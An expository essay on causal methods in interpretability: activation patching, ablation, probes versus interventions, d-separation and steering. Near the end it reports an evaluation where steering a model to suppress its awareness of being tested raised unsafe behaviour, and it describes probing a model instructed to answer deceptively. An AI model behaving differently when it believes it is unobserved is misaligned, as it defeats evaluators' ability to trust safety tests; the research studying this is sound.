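Some counterfactuals combine values from two different versions of events. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe an automated system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Let X be the colour of a car, Z whether it is speeding and Y whether the system issues a ticket. Colour might affect speeding, for instance because other drivers react differently to a red car. An auditor wants to know whether colour also affects the ticket by a more direct route. The natural direct effect of changing the colour from x to x′ is

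P(Y_x′,Z_x = y) − P(Y_x = y)

where Z_x is the value that Z would have had with the old colour. The first term is a "cross-world" quantity because it combines the new colour with behaviour that belongs to the old one. Wu and Wang place it on the top rung, since randomising the colours of cars would not determine it. The auditors in the example get around this by recolouring the cars in the footage, which leaves the recorded driving as it was.

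With a neural network, a researcher can compute cross-world quantities for any component. The researcher runs the network on input x and records the component's activation Z, then runs the network on x′ with Z replaced by the recorded value. This is activation patching, so researchers who patch activations routinely compute cross-world quantities. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a language model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The manager". If a researcher copies in one component's activation from a run on "The managers", the change in the model's preference is the indirect effect through that component.

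However, the exact effects measured for each route need not add up to the total effect. Suppose both inputs of the XOR network change from 0 to 1. The output is 0 before and after, so the total effect is 0. If b keeps its old value of 0 while everything else changes, the output is 1, so the natural direct effect is 1. If only b takes its new value, the output is again 1, so the indirect effect through b is also 1. Three reruns establish these values exactly, but we can't use them to divide the total effect into a share for each route.

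### Equal in value, different in meaning

Beckers proved a related result about language models at temperature 0. Suppose a user asked a model for its favourite colour and wonders what it would have answered if the question had been about food. At temperature 0 the model is a function from prompts to outputs, so the user can just ask the other question. In symbols,

P*(Y* = y* | X = x, Y = y, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

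where the asterisks mark the imagined run. The left side is a counterfactual probability given what actually happened. The right side is how often the model gives the answer y* to the prompt x*, which is a matter of association. The proof for temperature 0 relies on the absence of hidden variables: if the function depends on nothing but the prompt, seeing its output for one prompt cannot change what it returns for another.

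The result covers changes to the prompt, not interventions inside the model. Nothing inside the network causes the prompt, so observing a prompt is equivalent to setting it, and all three rungs coincide. An activation does have causes inside the network, so recording its usual values may not show what would happen if somebody overwrote it. For activations, the argument above therefore reduces counterfactuals to interventions but not to observations.

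For text sampled at higher temperatures, Beckers gets the same equation by treating each choice of token as truly random. This works because every token depends on all of the preceding text. If the prompt changes, each later token is chosen in a context that never arose in the original run, so that run provides no evidence about the choice. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A different first action might lead back to a state that the original run also visited, and what happened there would then be relevant. Beckers notes that the rungs no longer collapse in that setting.

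Beckers adds that the rungs have the same *extension* but not the same *intension*, meaning that their values agree but their meanings differ. A counterfactual is about what would or might have happened, while an observation is about what did happen. Their equality must be proved for a particular system, and it can stop holding. If a developer connects the same model to a web browser, the definitions don't change, but asking the other question a week later may no longer give the counterfactual answer.

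### Whether such claims can be verified

Joshi and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They hold that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which requires data in which known factors vary in known ways. They reason from Pearl's three steps: abduction, action and prediction. In their Eiffel Tower example, abduction would have to infer what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to the answer "Paris". In their view, activation patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model that the other two need. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

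Doubts of this kind are well founded elsewhere in science. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), even randomised experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements, and analysts have to choose a counterfactual assumption beyond what they can test. With the XOR network, however, a single run refutes the claim that the output on the input (1, 0) would have stayed at 1 if b had been 1.

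The objection of Joshi and colleagues seems mistaken for raw activations, given their own definitions. They define layer 0 as the input, every later layer as a fixed function of the one before, and the output as the last layer. In such a model, the recorded activations already contain everything abduction would infer. The weights supply the structural model, and running the remaining layers is the prediction step.

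If the patch replaces all of layer 5 with its values from "The Colosseum is in", the answer is trivial, because the later layers receive the same input as in the Colosseum run and must produce the same output. The counterfactual becomes informative when the patch replaces only part of the layer, such as the activations at one word, and the investigator has to specify which part.

The objection is much stronger for counterfactuals about human concepts, such as whether a model would have refused a request if it had not recognised the request as harmful. Nobody can overwrite "recognised as harmful" without first deciding which activations it corresponds to, and many different settings might count as its absence. The copy network is a simpler example of the same difficulty. Take the concept "a and b agree", which is true of the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Making them disagree by changing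 a gives 0, but doing so by changing b gives 1. Every weight is known and both reruns are exact, but there is no single answer to what the output would have been if they had disagreed until somebody specifies which input changes. In the XOR network, both edits happen to give 1.

More reruns do not solve this problem. Joshi and colleagues want evidence that ties a concept to particular activations, which requires examples where the concept varies separately from others. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method trained on those data cannot separate them. Most claims people care about refer to concepts such as refusal or honesty, so "largely unverifiable" may fairly describe the claims in the literature, though it is not true of networks in general.

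Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching in transformers coincides with "counterfactual conditioning", and whether anyone can construct tasks on which interventions and counterfactuals provably give different answers. By the argument for collapse, patching always coincides with the counterfactual if the input is known, the computation is deterministic and the edit specifies exact activations. The XOR network is a task on which the answers differ if "intervention" means an average over inputs, but no such task can exist for a single known run. It is uncertain whether patching gives the counterfactual when text was sampled without a recorded seed, when the edit is described in terms of concepts, or when the question doesn't specify what else should stay the same.

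### What stays the same in the edited run

Under the definition Joshi and colleagues use, a counterfactual holds fixed all other *external* factors. Everything inside the network that depends on the edited activation may change, including the text a language model goes on to write. Suppose a model reasons about a tax question for 200 words and concludes that a payment is deductible. An investigator edits an activation at the tenth word. If the model then continues freely, it may write different reasoning, and its conclusion will reflect the new words as well as the edit. If the investigator keeps the rest of the reasoning fixed, the edit can affect the conclusion only through the activations. The conclusion might change in only one of these cases. The investigator must also decide whether to repeat the edit at every later word.

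The same decision arises for components later in the network. In the Google DeepMind ablation study described earlier, later layers compensated for much of the ablation, so the measured effect was far smaller than it would have been with those layers held at their original values.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the result of a patch may also depend on where the replacement value comes from and how strongly the researcher applies it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a value from a clean run may be incompatible with the corrupted run that receives it. The output is still the correct counterfactual for that exact edit, but it may show little about what the component normally does.

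### Causes that single edits miss

Under the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. Mueller argues that interpretability research has inherited this approach and its known weaknesses. One weakness is in handling overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Removing any one of them doesn't change the effect, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will miss them all.

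Backup components create a similar problem, but exposing it takes a different experiment. Two small networks illustrate the difference. In the OR network, Y ← a OR b, and the input sets both a and b to 1. In the backup network, the input x is 1, and a main unit m copies it. A backup unit k switches on only if x is 1 and m is 0, and Y ← m OR k.

| Edit | OR network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
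| None | a = 1, b = 1, Y = 1 | m = 1, k = 0, Y = 1 |
| Set a (or m) to 0 and let the other unit respond | Y = 1 | k switches on, Y = 1 |
| Set a (or m) to 0 and hold the other unit at its original value | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
| Set both units to 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 |

Ablating a single unit can leave the output unchanged even if that unit helped produce it. In one network, unit m alone produces the output, but a backup takes over when m is ablated. Ablating m while holding the backup at its original value reveals m's role. In a second network, units a and b are both active, and either is enough to produce the output. Holding b at its original value doesn't reveal a's role, because b was already active, so the experiment has to edit both units. A network with 50 components has 1,225 pairs to test and about 10^15 possible combinations. Each of these experiments has a definite result, but there are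 too many to run them all.

Patching in the other direction can test whether a component is sufficient. If the OR network runs on the input (0, 0) and a researcher sets a to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1. So a is sufficient for the output in that run, although it was not necessary on the input (1, 1). Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions redundant circuits (groups of components that can each produce the behaviour) as a reason to combine patching with other tests. Its standard for strong evidence is that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This standard is sensible for a complete circuit, but it would exclude both a and m if applied to single components, because ablating either one leaves the output intact.

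### Chains of dependence

Mueller's other main concern is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a causal model of this example, A is the boulder, B ← A is the ducking and C ← (NOT A) OR B is the survival. With A = 1, all three variables are 1. Setting B to 0 changes C to 0. Setting A to 0 changes B to 0 but leaves C at 1.

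A researcher can therefore confirm every arrow in a diagram of a network by rerunning it and still be wrong about whether the first component affects the last, which has to be tested with a separate rerun. Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C must go through B. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Individual neurons will seldom meet either condition, since many neurons influence each one and many paths lead around it. Mueller suggests that the whole running total passed between layers could serve as the necessary bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

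Researchers can also miss part of a mechanism by looking only for components that affect the output. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They worked with features, which are patterns of activation that a separate tool extracts and a person can label. Their diagram included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it did not show how that feature arose. Mueller applied the same method with that feature as the target instead of the model's output. The new diagram showed features in layer 0 that respond to particular numbers, features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences.

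It also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the sampled text had many citations. A diagram with every such local dependence would soon be too large to read. Mueller advises including at least some of these dependences when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, and says to consider leaving them out when the aim is only to edit or prune it.

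## When recorded activations show what changing them would do

Edited reruns can answer both interventional and counterfactual questions, but getting from association to intervention is less simple. Recordings of ordinary runs are enough to calculate P(y | h = v), how often the output was y when an activation h happened to equal v. The effect of an edit is P(y | do(h = v)), how often the output is y when someone sets h to v in every run. The recordings are sometimes enough to calculate both, depending mainly on how much of the network h includes.

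### Recording a whole layer

Suppose that every path from the input to the output passes through h. The network then consists of two functions, h = f(x) and Y = g(h), since nothing computed before h can reach the output by another route. Suppose also that v occurs naturally, meaning that at least one input with a positive probability produces h = v. Then:

- In every recorded run where h was v, the output was g(v), whichever input produced it. So P(Y = y | h = v) is 1 if y = g(v) and 0 otherwise.
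- If somebody sets h to v on any input at all, the later layers receive v and return g(v). So P(Y = y | do(h = v)) is also 1 if y = g(v) and 0 otherwise.

The two probabilities are equal for every y, and one recorded run with h = v is enough to establish both. The input distribution matters only because some input in it must produce v; otherwise there are no runs to count. The two probabilities are still equal if a random choice follows h, such as a sampler's choice of token, as long as the random numbers are independent of the input. Both then equal the chance that the sampler picks y from the scores that v produces.

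In the chain X, H1, H2, Y that Asiaee uses, either hidden layer qualifies as h. Joshi and colleagues warn that even if a layer's activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, this doesn't establish what changing them would do, because earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If h is the whole layer, their own layer-by-layer definition of a network rules this out, because earlier layers can affect the refusal only through h. Their warning does apply if h is a part or a summary of the layer, which their notation allows, and most interpretability research is about parts and summaries.

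In a transformer, the residual stream is the most natural set that qualifies. It is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. It has one vector for each token position, and h has to include all of them.

| Set of activations | Does every path to the next token pass through it? |
|---|---|
| Residual stream between two layers, all positions | Yes |
| Residual stream at the last position, after the final attention layer | Yes, because nothing later reads the other positions |
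| Residual stream at one position, midway through the network | No, because later attention layers read the other positions too |
| Output of one attention layer, all positions | No, because the running total carries earlier results past it |
| One neuron, or one direction in the residual stream | No, because the rest of the layer carries information past it |

Even the first row holds only for the next token. The model processes each later token from the first layer up, and its early layers reuse the values they computed for the prompt before the edit. An edit to layer 20 doesn't change those values, so from the second token onwards the original prompt can affect the output through them, bypassing the edit.

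*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of a prompt, which animal a language model would later name. For Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) at every layer but the first. The experimenters then copied the last token's activations from one prompt into another, at all layers at once. Across the models they tried, fewer than 10 per cent of the edited runs produced the other prompt's animal, and fewer than 30 per cent produced any change in the answer. A likely reason is that the model could still use the rest of the original prompt when generating later words.

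The complete-layer result is exact, but it explains very little. A whole layer holds so many numbers that two different prompts will hardly ever produce the same value, so the runs with h = v usually all come from one prompt. The result is then as trivial as copying in all of layer 5 from the Colosseum prompt, and it does not show which part of the layer mattered.

### A unit that predicts the output without affecting it

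The copy network shows how recording part of a layer can give a different result from editing it. Its output is Y = a, so b has no effect on it. As before, x1 and x2 each equal 1 in half of the inputs, but now they match 90 per cent of the time.

| x1 (= a) | x2 (= b) | Share of inputs | Y as recorded | Y after do(b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
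| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

The runs with b = 1 are those in the second and fourth rows, and Y is 1 only in the fourth. Setting b to 1 changes nothing, so Y is then 1 in the third and fourth rows, as it was before. This gives

P(Y = 1 | b = 1) = 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.9
P(Y = 1 | do(b = 1)) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5

For b = 0, the corresponding figures are 0.1 and 0.5. So b seems to raise the chance of a 1 by 80 percentage points in the recordings, but its actual effect is zero. For a, which every effective path passes through, both figures are 1 when a = 1.

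The confounder is the input. It supplies both bits, one of which sets b while the other sets the output. It plays the part that natural resistance played in the hospital example, except that nobody could observe the patients' resistance and the investigator has every input on file. Conditioning on x1 removes the gap. Among inputs with x1 = 1, the output is always 1, whether b is 0 or 1, and among inputs with x1 = 0 it is always 0. Weighting these two groups by how common they are among all inputs gives

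P(Y = 1 | b = 1, x1 = 0) × P(x1 = 0) + P(Y = 1 | b = 1, x1 = 1) × P(x1 = 1) = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

which is the effect of the edit. The recorded figure was 0.9 because 90 per cent of the runs with b = 1 also have x1 = 1, as against 50 per cent of all runs.

So association and intervention are different quantities even when nothing is hidden. Full observation can make it possible to calculate the second from recordings of the first, but this still takes some knowledge of the network. Conditioning on x1 worked because x1 affects the output and b still varies when x1 is fixed. Conditioning on x2 as well would have left only one value of b in each group, with no other value to compare it to. In a language model, the prompt determines every activation, so conditioning on the whole prompt always causes this problem. Conditioning on less of the prompt requires knowing which aspects of it affect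 the output by routes other than the activation being edited. It is usually easier to make the edit and rerun the network.

Recordings can also hide a causal effect. On the same inputs, the XOR network outputs 1 in 10 per cent of runs both when b = 1 and when b = 0. The recordings therefore show no association between b and the output, even though flipping b changes the output in every run.

### Determinism and causal graphs

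A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Researchers also use these graphs to work out which variables should be independent in the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes the two assumptions behind this. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its effects. Under faithfulness, the only independences in the data are those the graph implies.

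The rule for finding the implied independences is d-separation. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper that first appeared in 1988, illustrate it with rain, which wets the pavement, which makes John slip. Anyone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about John's chances from hearing that it rained. A broken pipe could also wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated, but on a wet pavement they become related, since finding a broken pipe makes rain a less necessary explanation. In general, a set of variables Z d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it contains

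- a variable in Z at which two arrows do not meet head to head, or
- a variable at which two arrows do meet head to head, when neither that variable nor any of its effects is in Z.

Geiger and Pearl call a graph a perfect map of a probability distribution if d-separation and independence always coincide.

Faithfulness can fail when one variable is a deterministic function of another. Let x be a prompt, h = f(x) an activation that all paths from x to Y pass through, and Y an answer sampled from probabilities that depend on h. The graph is x → h → Y, which correctly implies that x and Y are independent given h. But h and Y are also independent given x, because x determines h. The graph does not imply this second independence, since it has an arrow directly from h to Y, so faithfulness fails.

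*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) points out that the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring a causal graph from data, goes wrong on a chain of this kind. The algorithm deletes the link between two variables if they are independent given other variables. It would delete the link between h and Y because of x, and the link between x and Y because of h. The inferred graph would then show no causes for the answer Y, even though the answer depends on the prompt.

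No other graph would do better. If a graph separates Y from h given x, and also separates Y from x given h, it must separate Y from x and h together, but here Y depends on them. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy effect of the mean. The same rule holds for probabilities when every combination of values can occur, as Verma and Pearl (2013) note in *Causal Networks*, but a deterministic function makes most combinations impossible. Faithfulness can also fail for other reasons, for example when X raises Z by one route and lowers it by exactly the same amount by another. A tiny change in either route would fix that failure, but changing the numbers doesn't help as long as h is a function of x.

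As long as the whole input counts as one variable, every independence that d-separation predicts in a network holds, but the rule misses some others that also hold. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about explaining a toy network, is therefore a little too strong in concluding that "determinism breaks d-separation". Geiger and Pearl already had a partial remedy called ID-separation, which also treats a path as blocked if the conditioning variables Z completely determine a variable on it. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that rules of this type still miss some simple cases.

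### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues start instead from a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treat everything else as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. When something is known, a history must also include any factors that this knowledge ties to those already in it. For example, once we know that two coins landed the same way up, each coin's history contains both coins. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it under every choice of probabilities for the factors. This holds for sums, averages and any other function of the variables, which d-separation cannot handle.

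In the two-bit network with inputs that agree 90 per cent of the time, x1 and x2 cannot both be factors because they are not independent. But x1 can be one, and the other can be a bit e that is 1 in 10 per cent of inputs and makes x2 differ from x1. The histories are then:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| a | x1 |
| b | x1 and e |
| Output of the copy network | x1 |
| Output of the XOR network | e |

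In the copy network, b and the output share x1, which explains the misleading 0.9. In the XOR network, b and the output share e, so the framework correctly treats them as structurally dependent. The recordings showed no association between them only because x1 was 1 in exactly half of the inputs. If x1 were 1 in 60 per cent of inputs, the XOR network would output 1 in about 7 per cent of runs with b = 1 and 14 per cent of runs with b = 0.

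However, histories do not show what an edit would do. The XOR output and a share no factor, so they are independent whatever the probabilities, yet flipping a always flips the output. Garrabrant and colleagues also define a "structural time", in which one variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's. With the factors above, the XOR output comes before b, although the network computes the output from b. The framework describes where a variable's randomness comes from, which is reasonable to want from data of unknown origin, but it cannot replace the network's equations. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them, but do not develop it.

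A neural network's causal graph is already known, so nobody has to infer it. McGrath and colleagues state in a section heading that "the compute graph is the causal graph". *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on single neurons shows that each one affects all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the known architecture. Faithfulness is an assumption used to discover graphs, and neither the complete-layer proof nor the values 0.9 and 0.5 depended on it.

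This reply seems right, but it doesn't help researchers who want a graph of averages, probe readings or other quantities they calculate from activations, since these are deterministic functions of variables already in the graph. An architecture's graph also has arrows nearly everywhere. In the copy network, it might well include an arrow from b to the output with a weight of zero.

### Information that a network carries but may not use

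Predicting the output from b would be right 90 per cent of the time, even though b has no effect on it. A probe of a real network can likewise be accurate when the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes two other ways an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something correlated with its target, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise.

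In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) probed a network that had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random layers scramble their input but do not erase it, so words like "dreadful" leave a trace in the activations that a probe can learn to recognise.

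Méloux and colleagues, who want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, therefore compared the trained BERT with 20 random versions instead of with guessing. For sentiment, every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The test is strict because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the result misses the usual threshold if even one random network matches the trained one. The experiment shows that a successful probe is poor evidence that training put the information there. Finding out whether the trained network uses that information requires an intervention.

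Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt in *Amnesic Probing*, which introduced the method of that name. They trained a linear probe to find a property in BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

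Elazar and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's activations to predict whether a word began a phrase. It was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94 per cent, while deleting coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reduced it to 62 per cent. Across the six properties they studied, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy. They suggested that BERT might process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the point they tested. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used the same information in another form.

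The original method could delete too much. Removing the 41 types of grammatical relation took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties with the original method and two that remove fewer directions, mean projection and LEACE. These two remove only one direction for each label, so 41 for grammatical relations. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each deletion, compared with 94 per cent before.

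| Property deleted | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

With the original method, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the collapse to 8.7 per cent is no evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations specifically. With the gentler methods, the matching random deletions left accuracy at about 94 per cent, so the smaller losses in the last two columns are better evidence that BERT uses the deleted properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable, so that finding still rests on the 2020 experiment. That experiment deleted only 36 and 22 directions for phrase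 boundaries, so the problem affected it less.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a probe weights most heavily are also those that most affect the model's answer. Their probe detected whether statements were true, in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that had been instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into features and compared the 16 that the probe weighted most heavily with the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive. Only 2 features were in both groups. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the features on half of the statements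 and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5. They found the sensitive features by calculating how small changes in each would alter the answer, which requires the model's weights as well as the recorded activations.

All of these studies used samples of text, but probes and interventions can disagree even when there is no sampling error. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed this in a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state. The researchers recorded the transformer's activations for every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by the sequence's probability. An ordinary linear probe recovered the state probabilities almost perfectly. But when the researchers moved the activations in the probe's directions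 to represent different probabilities, the network's predictions barely changed.

The cause lies in how such a probe assigns weights. For a direction in which the activations have variance s², and covariance c with the target, the weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose two directions each have a covariance of 0.001 with the target, and their variances are 1 and 0.0001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.001 and 10, so the probe relies almost entirely on the direction in which the activations hardly vary. A minute push in that direction is enough to change the probe's reading, and the rest of the network scarcely responds to it. With a suitable penalty, the probe's error was about 40 times larger, but the error in the network's predictions after an edit was about 100 times smaller.

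Emneby and colleagues took these recordings at the last position, after the final layer, where every path to the next symbol passes through h. The whole vector h therefore determines the network's prediction, and recording it shows what setting it to the same value would do. But editing h along the direction that best decodes the state probabilities has almost no effect. In a similar test on Llama 2, using the birth years of 8,000 people, edits along the ordinary probe's direction did no better than leaving the activations alone, while edits along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error. The researchers recommend choosing the size of the penalty by trying out interventions, since choosing it by decoding accuracy would lead to no penalty at all.

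## Distribution shift as what the ordering tracks

Recordings of a complete layer show what setting that layer to a given value would do, but only if some input produced that value. This suggests that when nothing is hidden, doing (the second rung) differs from seeing (the first) by also covering activations that do not occur naturally. The step from seeing to doing would then be a case of distribution shift, which in machine learning means a difference between the data behind a conclusion and the data it is applied to.

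Let h be a complete layer, so that Y = g(h), and let S be its support, the set of values that h takes on the inputs under study. Recordings determine g on S but nowhere else, because many functions agree on S and differ outside it. According to the thesis, experiments add only the values of g outside S.

A network's inputs can shift without its activations shifting, and vice versa. When a model trained on news articles receives poetry, its inputs change, but the network still computes every activation itself. New inputs may lead to layer values that old inputs also produced. An edit keeps the input and changes an activation, so an ordinary prompt can end up with an activation that the prompt would not produce on its own. But copying a whole layer from one ordinary prompt into another creates no new layer value.

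### Three rules that fit the same recordings

Suppose x1 always equals x2 in the copy network's inputs. Units a and b are then always equal too, and three rules for the output fit every recording.

| a | b | Recorded? | Y = a | Y = b | Y = a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The state a = 1, b = 0 separates the first rule from the other two. An investigator can reach it by setting b to 0 on the input (1, 1). The copy network then outputs 1, which leaves only "Y = a". The unusual input (1, 0) produces the same state and output, so in this case someone who couldn't edit the network could learn just as much by finding that input.

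New inputs can't separate every pair of rules. Only an edit can separate "Y = a" from the earlier alternative "Y = x1", because no input sets a to 0 while x1 is 1. Even recordings of every possible input can therefore leave an interventional question unanswered, so the thesis that the ordering tracks distribution shift has to be about shifts in activations.

### States that inputs can and cannot reach

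What we can learn from an edit therefore depends on whether any input produces the resulting state. The state is everything the later computation depends on, not just the edited activation.

| State after the edit | Example | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs on the inputs under study | a = 1, b = 1 | How the later layers behave in ordinary use |
| Occurs only on unusual inputs | a = 1, b = 0 | What the network would do if it received such an input |
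| Occurs on no input | x1 = 1, a = 0 | How the network's functions work, but not that any input would cause this behaviour |

In a language model, nearly every numerical edit belongs in the last row, at least if the match has to be exact. Steering, for example, adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. Prompts are strings of tokens, so they are countable, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first possibility. Even a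 vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

Exact coincidence is a very strict standard, because a steered state could be close enough to a natural one to have much the same effect on later layers. Experiments by Mishra and colleagues are more informative. In three open models, they tried to find prompts that would produce the steered activations. The candidate prompts' activations were far from the steered ones, and the prompts didn't reproduce the steered responses. But no search can cover all prompts, and a prompt might cause the same behaviour through different activations.

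The distinction matters for safety tests. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses under standard tests. When researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, and one steering vector led to a misalignment rate of 8 per cent. This is evidence about what the weights can produce, but it doesn't establish that a user could get the same result with a prompt.

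### How far the standard edits go

Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching differ in how they leave the support. Suppose again that x1 and x2 always match, that each equals 1 with probability 1/2, and that the investigator edits b.

| Edit | Resulting states (a, b) | Share outside the support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | Half |
| Mean ablation | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) | All |
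| Patching from a random run | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Half |

If x1 and x2 varied independently, zero ablation and patching would never leave the support, but mean ablation still always would. In the XOR network built from ReLU units, setting b to 0.5 makes the output 0.5 on every input, a value that no input produces without the intervention.

Patching inserts a value that really occurred, but its combination with the other values may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single coordinates is guaranteed to stay within a set of natural states only if the set contains every combination of the coordinates' natural values. A disc of radius r fails this condition, because combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point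 gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The activations of real networks are unlikely to meet the condition either.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations from a small number of learned features, and distributed alignment search, which swaps activations between runs along learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

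*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status for most components. How much this matters varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in accuracy on grammar tests after zero and mean ablation. In five of seven models, the units' average activations were close to zero, and the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

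Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different edits on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and looked at neurons that carry the verdict. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus its own, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement in the pair. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement is a dose of −4, far beyond the false statement's value. If the neuron's average over many statements is 4.2, mean ablation is a dose of 0.2. But the dose becomes large when the two statements give nearly equal values, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues.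 Patching from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability.

Between these two doses, the effects of later components on the verdict changed almost linearly, and lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so extending the line to the dose of a typical zero ablation would give the wrong answer. The thesis implies this behaviour for activations outside the natural range.

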